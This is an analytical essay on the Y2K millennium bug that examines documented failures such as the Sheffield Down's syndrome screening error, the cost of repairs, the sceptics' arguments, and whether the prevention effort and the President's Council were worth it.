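The failure that did the most harm to individuals happened in England and produced no warning. The Northern General Hospital in Sheffield used software to estimate the risk that a pregnant woman's baby would have Down's syndrome. It combined her blood test results with her age, weight and stage of pregnancy. The risk rises with the mother's age, and from 4 January 2000 the software calculated ages wrongly. An inquiry found that it wrongly classed 150 high-risk women as low risk, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. Four of the women had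 babies with Down's syndrome. Two others decided late in pregnancy to have abortions.

Staff noticed odd results but attributed them to a different mixture of women. The inquiry blamed overconfidence in a service that had worked well before. The error continued until a routine audit found it on 24 May. Thomas says instead that a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. The audit is the more likely explanation, because the women had their tests between the 14th and 18th weeks of pregnancy, and even the first of those affected would not normally have given birth by 24 May.

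The wrong results looked believable, unlike Mary Bandar's invitation to kindergarten. The Center's colour codes would not have revealed such a fault even in an American hospital, because the laboratory was working at full capacity.

### The claim of 15 reactor shutdowns

Thomas's lecture also lists "15 nuclear reactor shut-downs" in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. Its only source for this is an InformationWeek wire story from 2 January 2000, which has since been removed from the web, according to the note. Other reports from the time do not support the number.

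Computerworld's *U.S. Officials Cautious, Upbeat on Y2K Prospects* reported three plant shutdowns in the United States. One followed a transformer problem at Limerick in Pennsylvania, another a human error in Georgia, and the third a computer problem at Catawba that officials had not yet explained. EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K* said that the Limerick and Catawba reactors had shut down before the new year for reasons unrelated to Y2K. It attributed the Catawba shutdown to a turbine, although the plant's operator was still investigating. Computerworld also reported a shutdown in Japan after midnight, but the Senate committee's long list of Japanese faults does not include one.

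The figure may have begun as a count of minor faults. Modern Power Systems reported that the European Atomic Forum, an industry body, had counted 16 computer glitches at nuclear plants worldwide. Seven were in the United States, five in Japan, two in Spain and two in Britain, and most involved monitoring or data transfer. Without Britain, which is not on Thomas's list, the count is 14, and one case in Ukraine would make it 15.

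The Senate committee listed a fault that cut a Ukrainian nuclear plant's output by 45 per cent but did not shut it down. The committee had not verified the report, and *Year 2000 rolls smoothly by Soviet-designed reactors* (1999), from INSP, an American programme that worked with those reactors, describes a smooth transition. Without the original story, this explanation is only a guess. There is good evidence for about 16 minor faults at nuclear plants, but none for 15 shutdowns caused by Y2K.

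### Why the record is incomplete

Most failures probably never became public. The government could not make private companies report them, and on 3 January Koskinen said that some companies were probably having minor problems and not telling the Center. A company that corrected a fault before customers noticed had nothing to gain by announcing it and risked a lawsuit. Someone working in finance wrote in Scientific American's *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's* that their firm's applications had been failing in minor ways since several days before 1 January. The writer knew of similar trouble at other firms, some of it serious, and thought there was almost no chance that any of it would become public. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with what Koskinen suspected.

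Information from abroad was even more limited. Embassy staff could say whether the lights and telephones worked, but they could not check with every private company. On the website of the International Y2K Cooperation Center, 32 countries, including Britain, Canada, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported incidents in some of them. Some governments may have wanted to avoid embarrassment. The website, like the American system, also focused on problems that reduced a sector's capacity, so a government could honestly leave out a broken cash register or a hospital's misdated records.

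The Senate committee compiled its own list of incidents from public and private sources, including news services, and warned that it could not verify each one or attribute it to Y2K. Some entries do not belong in a count of date faults. The list gives no cause for a half-hour power cut in Carson City, Nevada, and an emergency telephone failure in Minneapolis came from a system upgrade on 30 January. Errors in Milwaukee's telephone directory came from software that the company had updated to make it compliant. The list also omits most of the failures that companies kept to themselves.

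The count may also have missed later failures. The Center stopped full operations on 7 January and collected daily emails from federal agencies only until the end of the month, though it planned to reopen for the leap day. The consulting firm Gartner had expected Y2K failures to peak in the middle of 2000, and the committee thought that unrepaired programs might produce wrong reports later in the business year. By then, the main system for collecting reports had closed. The low count therefore covers only failures that were visible, early and reported, whatever it implies about the danger that had existed.

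### The Council closes

The temporary bodies set up for Y2K closed within about a month of one another. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center was due to close on 1 March. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* reported that the Council stayed open to watch for leap-day problems. The Council issued its final report on 29 March and ended on 31 March, according to The IT Law Wiki. In its last report, the Senate committee saw some risk in breaking up successful programmes so quickly and scattering the people who had learned how the systems worked.

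Organisations also still had to replace temporary patches and repair less important systems they had put off. The committee reported that most fixes outside the United States consisted of setting clocks back to an earlier year, which somebody would eventually have to correct.

The government's main policy on protecting infrastructure continued, though the Council had not created it. Presidential Decision Directive 63, issued in May 1998, set a goal of being able to protect the country's critical infrastructure within five years. It required the executive branch to assess how vulnerable services such as energy, banking and water were to computer attack. As with Y2K, private companies owned most of the systems.

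The official coordinating this work told a GAO meeting that it was following the same partnership approach as the Y2K effort, citing Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where companies in one sector could exchange information about threats and weaknesses. By mid-June 2000, finance and telecommunications each had a center, and several more were expected that year. Congress was also considering a bill on sharing computer security information that borrowed much from the 1998 disclosure law.

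Agencies kept much of what they had produced for Y2K. Koskinen said that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before the Y2K work, and that many now did. The State Department expected to reuse its test plans, which included scripts for testing more than dates, and its contingency plans would apply whatever caused the systems they covered to fail. The Defense Department had traced how information moved through its systems during each main mission, and planned to use what it had learned in routine exercises. GAO collected these examples from the agencies' own accounts and did not check them.

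In September 2000, GAO warned that it was "critical that the momentum" from the Y2K effort not be lost. According to GAO, some had already been lost because nobody had maintained the same focused, government-wide leadership after the Council closed. OMB agreed that the momentum could be useful but added that infrastructure protection, unlike Y2K, needed long-term research.

An official responsible for infrastructure protection on the Chief Information Officers Council had testified in January that a lack of current funding was one of the main things stopping agencies from starting projects immediately. GAO's report also cited recent audits that had found significant computer security weaknesses at 24 of the largest federal agencies. These included weak or missing plans for keeping services running, less than a year after agencies had prepared contingency plans for the rollover.

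## Was a disaster averted or the danger overstated?

Few serious failures were reported in January 2000. Either programmers had repaired the dangerous faults in time, or few of the faults had been dangerous. People who argue over which is true usually mix three questions: whether the fault was real, whether the repairs were worth their cost, and whether the Council made any difference.

The fault was real, and the serious sceptics accepted that. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, encountered it in 1986 while working for a British bank that was installing new accounting software. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) recalls that the software used two-digit years, so 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before the millennium, followed by 90-day deposits and finally ordinary current accounts. The bank installed it anyway and later spent a great deal of money fixing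 it.

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, had doubted the danger in print before the rollover. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he calls the claim about old mainframe programs plausible but objects to extending it to personal computers and then to almost anything with a chip. The dispute is about how much harm the faults would have done if the systems' owners had waited to fix them.

### What the repairs cost

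The usual estimate of Y2K's cost to the United States is about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, or $365 per resident. It comes from *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell 1999), a Commerce Department study that the Council had requested. The federal government's share was about $8.5 billion.

There was no agreed way to count the spending, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed several differing estimates in its final report. Koskinen gave a lower figure for worldwide spending in an interview on 18 January 2000, published in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). He assumed that the United States had spent close to half of the total.

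| Estimate by | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | about $100 billion | – |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner Group | $150–225 billion | – |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | – | $500 billion |
| Koskinen | about $100 billion | $200 billion |

American spending peaked in 1998 at about $32 billion, according to Nextgov's *Biggest Y2K costs behind U.S* (1999). Many organisations spent some of their money replacing old systems that they would have replaced within a few years anyway. Koskinen thought this had happened in 20 to 25 per cent of federal cases. Prevention therefore cost less than $100 billion, but nobody knows how much less.

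The cost was also usually under 1 per cent of an organisation's operating revenue, according to *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001), so managers could spend first and adjust their budgets later. This made repairs faster, but it probably also meant that many managers never had to show that a particular repair was worth the money.

When the Commerce Department published its estimate of Y2K costs, Commerce Secretary William Daley said that the potential cost of doing nothing was "far greater", according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999). He was judging what would happen if nothing were done, which nobody could observe.

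### The case for repair

In the January interview, Koskinen said that if everybody had stopped work on the problem two years earlier, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January. Banks would have struggled to calculate what they owed and were owed, payroll systems would have failed, and telephone and some power systems would have deteriorated over time. Los Angeles County had checked thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60 per cent would have stopped working, leaving it unable to pay benefits or its own staff.

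This is a good argument for repairing a county's payroll, but hardly anyone had proposed that the whole country stop work in early 1998. Quiggin's alternative was to repair the most critical systems and fix the rest on failure. Koskinen replied that no bank, power company or telephone company he knew thought it could have done as well on half the money. Those companies' managers had authorised the spending, so they were unlikely to call it wasteful. Large companies also kept raising their Y2K budgets as their own experts found the work harder than expected. This is stronger evidence, although fear of lawsuits could have had the same effect.

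The Senate committee defended the spending on different grounds. Testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the risks of doing less were too great. This defense rests on what was reasonable to believe at the time, so it could be right even if the repairs prevented little.

Engineers close to the work were unsure beforehand. At a conference of Y2K managers that Umpleby attended in late January 2000, an annoyed audience member asked Joe Weiss of the Electric Power Research Institute why he had not told people that the grid would work. Weiss replied that his colleagues had been fairly confident but might have missed something. Hewlett-Packard had bought 60 satellite telephones in case the ordinary ones failed.

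Thomas lists faults that tests found before 2000:

- The field equipment that activates Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have worked.
- A Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down.
- The US Coast Guard found errors that would have caused ships to lose steering control and fire detection.
- BP's exploration business told its consultants that one error on its oil platforms justified the whole programme.

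The quality of this evidence varies. The BP story came from Thomas's own consultants, and the Swedish and Coast Guard cases came second-hand from a website. In February 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained that rumours of huge test failures kept turning out to be gross misstatements, while companies played down real faults because they were worried about their image.

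The food company Kraft's results are more useful because they include the tests that found nothing. Kraft tested 832 programmable controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery. About 10 per cent of them used dates, and 4 per cent of those, or about three controllers, had a fault. That is a low rate, but Kraft could not have known which three were faulty without testing, and it would have had to stop any production line that might be undercooking food.

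Thomas also repeats an account of a real failure at an aluminium plant. Its control software subtracted the number of days counted so far that year from 366. On 31 December 1996, the last day of a leap year, the result was zero, but the software could handle only positive numbers. The whole system shut down, damaging equipment. Staff at a sister plant with the same software heard about the failure in time to switch to manual control.

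The most detailed account of how a date fault could have led to a humanitarian emergency concerns Russia and Ukraine. Umpleby reports that the systems monitoring their nuclear reactors were not compliant in the spring of 1999, so without repairs the operators would have had to shut the reactors down. A shut-down reactor still needs electricity for months to cool its core. The other power stations could not have supplied both the reactors and the population, and Russian policy was to supply the reactors first, which would have left the population short of electricity in winter. American and European organisations helped local engineers repair the essential equipment.

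These cases show that some faults would have done harm, but not how common such faults were. Thomas accepts that people exaggerated the threat, partly to sell equipment and partly to get attention for a real problem. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew contained no clock, so that customers would have to replace it.

### The sceptical case

Anderson's doubts are especially credible because he published them on 11 December 1999, before anyone knew the outcome, and had initially been worried himself. In July 1998 he told colleagues there was perhaps a 5 per cent chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut lasting more than 48 hours, and a 15 per cent chance of lesser but still significant disruption. He put the chance of indirect harm from business failures overseas at 60 per cent, and the chance of no measurable economic damage at only 20 per cent.

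He changed his mind after the university surveyed its own equipment. Cambridge has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which together resemble a wide range of small and medium-sized organisations. The colleges work much like hotels, the medical departments treat patients, and the physicists run particle accelerators. Each unit listed its systems, identified the critical ones, and either tested them or asked the suppliers about them.

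Most of the systems were fine, and most of the faulty ones only needed somebody to reset the date by hand in January. Others, such as a heart recorder whose tapes doctors interpret straight away, would print a wrong date that did not matter. The university replaced several radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms, but these also had workarounds. For example, someone can replace a failed electronic lock with a metal one in half an hour. Anderson found no fault that would have seriously affected the university's work if everyone had ignored it until January. He concluded that the average small business owner who was doing nothing was behaving rationally.

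The main weakness of this conclusion is that Anderson set aside the systems whose makers had supplied a correction in time. These systems included all the affected major equipment, such as magnetic resonance scanners, and would have failed without the corrections. A small organisation could safely do little partly because its suppliers had already made these corrections. Anderson also did not extend the conclusion to large banks. He still thought one might collapse because it could not repair its central systems in time or work around them.

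Quiggin goes further and argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. One of his reasons is that competent engineers know date calculations are error-prone and do not make critical devices depend on them. A device that did would fail whenever somebody changed its battery and the clock reset. Where failure is intolerable, engineers add independent backups or make the system fail safely, as when the barriers at a level crossing drop if the power goes off. Quiggin also notes that past leap years must have caused many date errors, apparently too minor for anyone to publicise. The aluminium plant is a counterexample to both points, but one badly designed plant does not show that such designs were common.

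Another argument uses Gartner's prediction of when failures would occur. According to Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2004), an earlier version of the same paper, Gartner expected 35 per cent of failures in 1999, 10 per cent on 1 January 2000 and 55 per cent during the rest of 2000. On these figures, 2000 would bring about twice as many failures as 1999. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate was that none would fail in 2000, even without further repairs.

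This inference is too strong. The systems that had to process dates in 2000 before the year began were mostly financial, and large organisations had often repaired those first. For equipment with embedded chips, a Gartner chart that the Senate committee reprinted put a spike in failures at the rollover itself. A quiet 1999 was therefore much more reassuring about accounting software than about power stations. The absence of critical failures in 1999 was also a poor basis for a forecast. Even if the expected number had been one, there would have been a 37 per cent chance of seeing none, assuming such failures were independent.

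Quiggin's best evidence comes from those who prepared least. He quotes the Council's final report, which cited surveys showing that over 70 per cent of companies had already had Y2K faults before the rollover, almost all without the public noticing. The Council concluded that most faults could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin reasonably replies that this amounts to a successful policy of fix on failure. He then applies the conclusion to the great majority of systems in large companies and government agencies, which is harder to justify. A shop can reset a date in minutes, but Koskinen pointed out that the major banks had millions of lines of code and had needed several years to prepare.

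Italy is the sceptics' main example among countries. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the body's head estimated that year that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year.

Forecasts for other countries were worse. *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that Gartner expected a "mission-critical failure" at 15 per cent of companies in the United States, half of those in Japan, and at least two-thirds of those in China, Russia and several poorer Asian countries. No failures on that scale became visible in any of these countries.

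Some officials doubted such forecasts at the time. In March 1999, the Australian Treasury told the cabinet that the foreign ministry's paper on Y2K was "overly pessimistic", according to The Canberra Times. The ministry had cited estimates of up to $3.2 trillion in total costs. The Treasury was puzzled that the paper rated Japan and Germany as high risks, and it thought that firms would plan around a date they knew in advance. The Treasury was right, although it based its view on how firms behave and had not inspected their systems.

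### Testing the replies

Defenders of the repairs say that countries like Italy had either done more than outsiders realised or had less to repair, but some of their explanations support the sceptics' case.

The Senate committee thought it had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999 and how much multinational companies had helped. When Italy's national coordinator began checking with the main utilities, he or she heard that they had already fixed the problem. According to Umpleby, multinationals had been working with the utilities to protect their own operations, and nobody had told the government. Shell ran technical training for its suppliers. The news report *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse* says Motorola paid overtime for support staff who helped keep paging and radio networks running in Italy.

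Spending figures also show that Italy did some Y2K work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center divided each country's Y2K spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough substitute for its number of digital systems. Thomas reproduces the results for three of the countries below.

| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 per telephone line |
|---|---|
| Sweden | $318 |
| United States | $195 |
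| Italy | $97 |
| Venezuela | $38 |
| Bulgaria | $2 |

By this measure, Italy spent half as much as the United States. The gap over the whole period was probably wider, because the United States had done much of its work before 1999 and Italy had started late. The Center argued that the real differences between countries were smaller than they looked, but its index ranges from $2 to $318. The argument that countries made their repairs late is strong for Italy's utilities but weak for Bulgaria.

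Repairs had become much cheaper for those who started late. In 1996, repairing business software cost $1 to $2 a line, and people expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998, but automated tools eventually cut it to a few pennies. Late starters could also skip checking equipment that others had already cleared. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts, which about a year of testing had shown not to have a problem. In mid-1999, the American chemical industry and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure listing the few systems at risk in a chemical plant. Only six to eight manufacturers made the supervisory control systems used in power grids, pipelines and water networks, so a few corrections could serve many owners.

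Quiggin answers that if others' results were enough, checking vast numbers of individual devices can't have been essential, and that if waiting was so cheap, Australia should have waited too. But somebody had to do the checking before anyone could know which devices to skip. His second answer is more persuasive for a single country of moderate size. Not every country could have waited at once, though, and the United States, with about a quarter of the world's computers, was poorly placed to wait for others.

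Most foreign fixes had only set the clocks back, and in Russia and Ukraine operators ran the fossil-fuel power stations by hand because their automatic systems had date faults. Both workarounds confirm that the faults existed, but they also show that cheap measures could keep a power station running, which is close to what the sceptics argued. These measures would be less useful to a bank, which needs the correct date to calculate interest and has too many transactions to process by hand.

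**Less dependence on computers.** Koskinen said that many power and telephone systems in developing countries used analogue equipment that did not rely on dates. John Hamre, the US Deputy Defense Secretary, admitted that Pentagon analysts might have assumed that the rest of the world worked like the United States. This explanation is convincing for poor countries, so their quiet rollover is weak evidence about New York. Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were in wide use. He adds that old mainframe code was supposed to be the main problem, so less advanced countries that used computers to any real extent should have had more trouble.

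Companies certainly hid some failures, but only small faults could have stayed out of the news this way, since nobody can hide a week-long power cut. The managers at the January conference classed 80 per cent of failures as insignificant, 16 per cent as brief interruptions and 4 per cent as significant. Low demand may also have hidden some of the damage. Many owners had shut equipment down for New Year's Eve, and by one report electricity use was a third of normal, so other power plants could easily replace the output of those that failed.

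The replies show that Italy is not an example of a country that did nothing. They don't support the forecasts, though, which assumed that countries so far behind could not catch up. There is also no good comparison for the largest financial systems, because no major country seems to have left its banks unrepaired. Central banks and market regulators around the world worked together on the problem. The best evidence for these financial systems is what their owners found when they tested them.

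### The fall in the expected chip failure rate

Embedded chips were the main reason people feared blackouts. In late 1998 and early 1999, the Senate committee heard that 2 to 3 per cent of them would fail. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001 per cent, 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. If there were 25 billion chips, the lower of the published counts, the expected number of failures fell from at least 500 million to 250,000.

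The two rates may measure slightly different things. A British government leaflet that Thomas cites reported that about 5 per cent of embedded systems, and over half of the more sophisticated ones, failed compliance tests in 1997. One system may contain many chips, and a system that failed a test did not always stop working. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, failure in such equipment often meant only that managers received incorrect information.

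A harmless chip could also be part of a vulnerable system. Koskinen gave the example of airport runway lights, whose chips did not use the date but fed information to a control system that did. Searching for bad chips led engineers to check these control systems, which few people had considered before, so the search had some value even though most of the chips were fine.

The new estimate came too late to save much of the money. Brown and Campbell put spending at about $30 billion a year from 1997, so American organisations had spent over $80 billion by the end of September 1999. Quiggin thinks the evidence was decisive by the middle of 1999. Even if he is right, stopping all work then would have saved only about $15 billion that year, plus any later spending, and some of that money went on systems he agrees needed repair.

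Saving more would have required better information in 1998. As tests cleared lifts and other types of equipment, owners could have stopped checking those types and moved the money to control systems. The low failure rate for chips did not justify cutting repairs to payroll or banking software, because the faults there were in the programs.

Poor sharing of test results delayed this narrowing in some places. Britain's Medical Devices Agency refused to set up a central store of results, saying it could not verify them and that spreading unverified claims would be irresponsible. Anderson complained that hundreds of hospitals and research institutes therefore had to write to the same manufacturers and got the same evasive answers. American hospitals had a shared federal website for such results.

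### When early repair pays

Whether to repair a system early depends on more than whether it has a fault. If the owner waits, there is some probability, *p*, that the system fails. The owner then pays for a later repair and suffers damage until it is finished. Early repair is cheaper on average when

early repair cost < *p* × (later repair cost + damage).

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from real systems.

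| | Shop till | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Early repair | $500 | $10 million |
| Probability of failure if left alone | 30% | 30% |
| Later repair | $600 | $15 million |
| Damage before repair | $400 | $200 million |
| Expected cost of waiting | 0.3 × $1,000 = $300 | 0.3 × $215 million = $64.5 million |
| Cheaper choice | Wait | Repair early |

Both systems are equally likely to fail, but the shopkeeper should wait and the payment company should repair early. Early repair is justified for the shopkeeper only if the probability of failure is above 50 per cent, and for the payment company if it is above about 5 per cent. Even someone who thought the experts had exaggerated the probability sixfold, giving 30 per cent when it was really 5, should still have repaired the payment system.

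The shopkeeper's calculation leaves out harm to other people. If the faulty till would also charge customers twice, costing them $700 that the shop never repays, the expected cost of waiting rises to 0.3 × $1,700 = $510. Early repair is then slightly cheaper than waiting for society as a whole, but not for the shop. Brown and Campbell gave such spillovers as one reason for public involvement in Y2K.

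The calculation also depends on somebody noticing the failure promptly. Fix on failure therefore works worst when a system produces wrong answers that look believable. The laboratory in Sheffield that misclassified pregnant women's risk did not notice for over four months, so the damage kept growing.

In *Y2K*, looking back after 25 years, Quiggin agrees with the programmers that mission-critical systems needed repair where exact timing was essential. In 2005 he gave the example of an aircraft's navigation system, as distinct from programs that run in batches at set times. But many payroll and benefit systems run in batches, and a failure there can still do a lot of damage.

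Programmers made similar objections in the comments on his later article. One had worked on software for pathology laboratories and had found faults that would have affected their services. The programmer explained that samples perish and some tests are urgent, so a breakdown also creates a backlog that staff must clear quickly. When another mentioned the cost of miscalculated capital gains tax, Quiggin answered that such calculations go wrong for many reasons and that people mostly fix them afterwards. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much damage such faults would have done before someone fixed them.

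### How much the quiet rollover proves

A second illustrative calculation shows why people keep citing places like Italy in this argument. Suppose that someone starts with even odds that the danger was serious, meaning that unrepaired systems would have caused long and widespread disruption, or that people had overstated it.

This person first learns that well-repaired systems came through quietly. That was likely on either view: say 90 per cent likely if the danger was serious, since good repairs usually work, and 99 per cent likely if it was overstated. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the danger was serious becomes

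(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.48.

People cite the smooth rollover in American banks as proof either that the repairs worked or that they were unnecessary, but it hardly helps to distinguish between the two. Someone who gave each explanation a 50 per cent chance before considering this evidence would still be close to 50 per cent afterwards.

The person then learns that places with little repair were quiet too. If the danger was serious, this should have been surprising, with a likelihood of perhaps 30 per cent, against 95 per cent if it was overstated. The probability of "serious" falls to

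(0.48 × 0.3) / (0.48 × 0.3 + 0.52 × 0.95) = 0.22.

The replies about late repair, borrowed fixes and manual operation make the quiet less surprising. If they raise the 30 per cent to 70, the probability of "serious" is 40 per cent instead of 22. It would return to 48 only if quiet in those places were equally likely on both views, which is hard to accept because several of the replies are weak.

The exact percentages depend on the numbers chosen. A single probability is also too crude, because the evidence suggests that the danger was serious for some kinds of system and overstated for others. Repairing the large financial and benefit systems was very probably worth the money. The embedded chip threat was far smaller than people feared, and many small organisations could have waited. Nobody has divided the $100 billion between these categories, so the share that was wasted is unknown.

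### What the Council itself added

Even if every dollar of repair was well spent, the Council may not deserve the credit. Its contribution has to be judged against what would have happened without it, given the same Congress, auditors, budget office, regulators and worried companies.

Much of the work would have gone ahead without the Council. Americans were already spending about $30 billion a year on Y2K in 1997, before it existed. In his foreword to Brown and Campbell's study, Robert Shapiro, the Commerce Department's under secretary for economic affairs, described total spending as the result of millions of business judgements by firms that stood to lose money if their critical systems failed. In the federal government, OMB had brought its final deadline forward before Koskinen arrived, so the rise in compliance after March 1998 can't be attributed to him alone.

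The Senate committee warmly praised the Council, especially for its partnerships with industry, which it said had let organisations finish the work more efficiently. It also gave special credit to Moynihan, Horn, Alan Greenspan of the Federal Reserve, and Arthur Levitt of the SEC, and described at length what its own hearings and letters had achieved. Each of these may have helped, but they all acted on the same organisations over the same two years, so their contributions to the single outcome are hard to separate.

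Britain offers a rough comparison. By Anderson's account, ministerial responsibility there passed from a junior minister who mainly dealt with small business to the Leader of the House of Commons, who had hardly any civil servants to help. Britain still had a smooth rollover, which suggests that a country could get through without a single strong coordinator in the head of government's office. It doesn't show what happens with no central body at all, because Britain had a publicly funded agency, Action 2000, to promote repairs.

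Italy makes the Council's international record harder to judge. Koskinen had helped arrange the United Nations meeting of December 1998, and Umpleby reports that the Italian government learned about Y2K through it. But if Umpleby is right about the multinationals, the utilities were getting help without the government's knowledge. The meeting may have mattered more elsewhere. According to the Senate committee, Koskinen said that probably half of the December delegates did not know why they were there, and by June 1999 nearly all the countries attending had started a serious national effort.

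The Council might have been worth having even if its effect was small, because it was cheap. Its largest known expense, the $50 million Information Coordination Center, was 0.05 per cent of the country's estimated Y2K spending. If the Council saved companies one-thousandth of that spending by helping them share test results, it saved $100 million. But its publicity could also have added to the waste by persuading small firms to pay for work they did not need, although Koskinen said he advised them to find out what was at risk and not to buy everything new.

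Measuring the Council's effect would have required records of what companies and agencies planned to do before it contacted them, or a comparison between industries that got a working group early and similar ones that got one late. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison. The Council may have prevented serious failures, or it may mainly have made ongoing repairs somewhat faster and cheaper.

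## Why prevention earned little credit and was never properly evaluated

In his first press interview as chair, Koskinen called the post "the greatest bag holder job in the world". He explained in Government Executive that if all went well, everyone would ask what the fuss had been about, and if it didn't, they would want the name of the man in charge. On New Year's Day 2000, people began saying that the effort had been an overreaction.

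Officials who do nothing face criticism too. A programmer commenting on Quiggin's article 25 years after the rollover listed the story that the media would write in each case, and Quiggin agreed with the list:

| | Little goes wrong | Something serious goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officials prepared | They wasted money | They missed the thing that failed |
| Officials did not prepare | They were foolish but lucky | They should have foreseen it |

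The four cases describe Y2K too bleakly, because nobody earns praise in any of them. GAO and the Senate committee praised the Council warmly, and Koskinen went on to chair the mortgage company Freddie Mac and to run the IRS. But the praise came mostly from people who had taken part in the work or supervised it. The sceptics did no better with the public. Quiggin says those who had correctly predicted a quiet rollover got "vindication, but no credit".

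Stuart Culbertson, who ran the Y2K programme of the Canadian province of British Columbia, was challenged within weeks for spending too little and then for spending too much. He recalls in Canadian Government Executive that a month before the rollover, the media reported that the province was spending less per person than any other, and a committee of the legislature questioned whether it was enough. After the rollover, the same committee called him back to explain why he had spent so much on something that didn't happen. His cabinet did applaud him, although before the rollover its ministers, who normally guarded their right to make announcements, had been content to let him make them.

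Aidan Davison, an Australian environmental researcher, told Slate in 2009 that anyone who avoids a problem is left without evidence of having done so. In a Gallup poll on 28 December 1999, 70 per cent of Americans thought major Y2K problems were likely in other countries. When those countries also had a quiet New Year, it looked like evidence that the experts had been wrong about the danger everywhere.

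### Quiggin's argument about incentives

Quiggin attributes what he regards as overspending to the incentives of individual officials. An official who recommended fix on failure could expect only modest thanks for saving money, because most of the benefit would go to society as a whole, but would be blamed for any serious failure that people attributed to Y2K, rightly or wrongly. An official who recommended full repair risked very little, because a quiet rollover could always be credited to the repairs.

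The threat of lawsuits made this imbalance worse. Quiggin argues that American jurors have little sympathy for organisations that knowingly ignore a small risk. Y2K was easy to explain to a jury and, apart from embedded chips, it had a complete though expensive cure. He thought a company that skipped the repairs and whose systems then failed was virtually certain to lose in court. Spending too much carried no similar risk. Predictions that civilisation would end also helped the advocates of full repair, who could present themselves as the sensible centre and dismiss fix on failure as the opposite extreme.

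US Air Force staff described much the same pressures. In the National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, technical managers, who dealt with software failures every day, complained about senior leaders whose careers a failure could end. One office tried to estimate how likely its programs were to fail, but its leaders would not accept any risk. Another manager spent two or three days answering the Pentagon's questions about systems so minor that users would have switched to pencil and paper if the systems had failed.

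Legal fears added to the work. Air Force leaders demanded "due diligence", which nobody formally defined, and staff took it to mean doing everything possible. An Air Force writer warned in 1998 that people might have to testify in court if a critical system failed. At one base, staff spent months on an inventory that included checking whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was compliant, and someone there said they had wasted ten months of their life. These complaints are direct evidence of waste, though they came from frustrated people and nobody calculated what the lost time cost.

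Without such evidence, Quiggin's argument shows only that officials would lean towards repair and that a quiet rollover would hide any excess. Whether they leaned too far depends on the system. Suppose that an official who advises waiting gains 1 unit of credit if nothing fails and suffers 99 units of blame if something does, while advising repair brings neither. (The numbers are illustrative.) If *p* is the probability of failure, advising the organisation to wait is worthwhile for the official only when

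(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 99,

which means when *p* is below 1 per cent. In the earlier example of the shop till, waiting was cheaper for the owner unless the probability of failure was above 50 per cent, so this official would repair a great many tills for no good reason. With the payment system, where the threshold was about 5 per cent, the official would waste money only if the probability was between 1 and 5 per cent. Now take a control system that costs $10 million to repair and would cause $5 billion of losses if it failed. Repair is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2 per cent, and here the official would be too willing to wait. The fear of blame therefore probably wasted most on minor systems, which is also where the Air Force managers saw the waste.

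Quiggin argues that English-speaking countries reacted most strongly because of lawsuits and because news travels quickly between countries that share a language. Both explanations are reasonable, but Sweden fits neither. It spent considerably more per telephone line in 1999 than the United States did, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center's figures.

Culbertson challenges those who call Y2K a scam to name one organisation that was confident enough to do nothing. On Quiggin's account, hardly any organisation would have dared to do nothing even if the danger had been small, which weakens the challenge. Quiggin's own experience does show that a sceptic could have some influence. He sat on the board of a government body that mostly produced reports and had no date-dependent systems, and he objected to instructions that went as far as checking the microwave ovens. He says he had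 some success in moving the effort to general risk management.

### Markets, public opinion and organised interests

Kevin Quigley, a Canadian scholar of public policy, compared the American and British programmes in *Responding to Crises in the Modern Infrastructure* (2008), examining how far each government was responding to market pressures, public opinion and organised interests. *Explaining risk regulation regimes* considers the same influences and tests whether governments do only the minimum needed when people cannot easily learn about a risk or protect themselves through contracts and the courts. Only one of its four cases, the regulation of dogs, came close to that minimum.

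Parts of the American Y2K programme would pass this test. For example, companies could not easily find out whether their suppliers were ready, and the 1998 disclosure law addressed one reason for this. The search for date faults in Air Force cars went well beyond what the test would justify.

Public attention can't explain how the effort began. According to Gallup (1999), the share of Americans who had seen or heard "a great deal" about Y2K rose from 39 per cent in December 1998 to 64 per cent in late August 1999. By that December the Council was already ten months old, and American spending peaked that year. Public attention may still have made it harder to cut back in 1999, when the evidence on embedded chips was improving.

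The computer industry gained a great deal from Y2K, but Quiggin doubts that its interests explain the policy, because suppliers and consultants mostly exploited an existing concern and did not lobby extensively. He perhaps slightly understates their lobbying, since the Information Technology Association of America had lobbied for White House leadership. But Congress, GAO and worried regulators had their own reasons to press for action.

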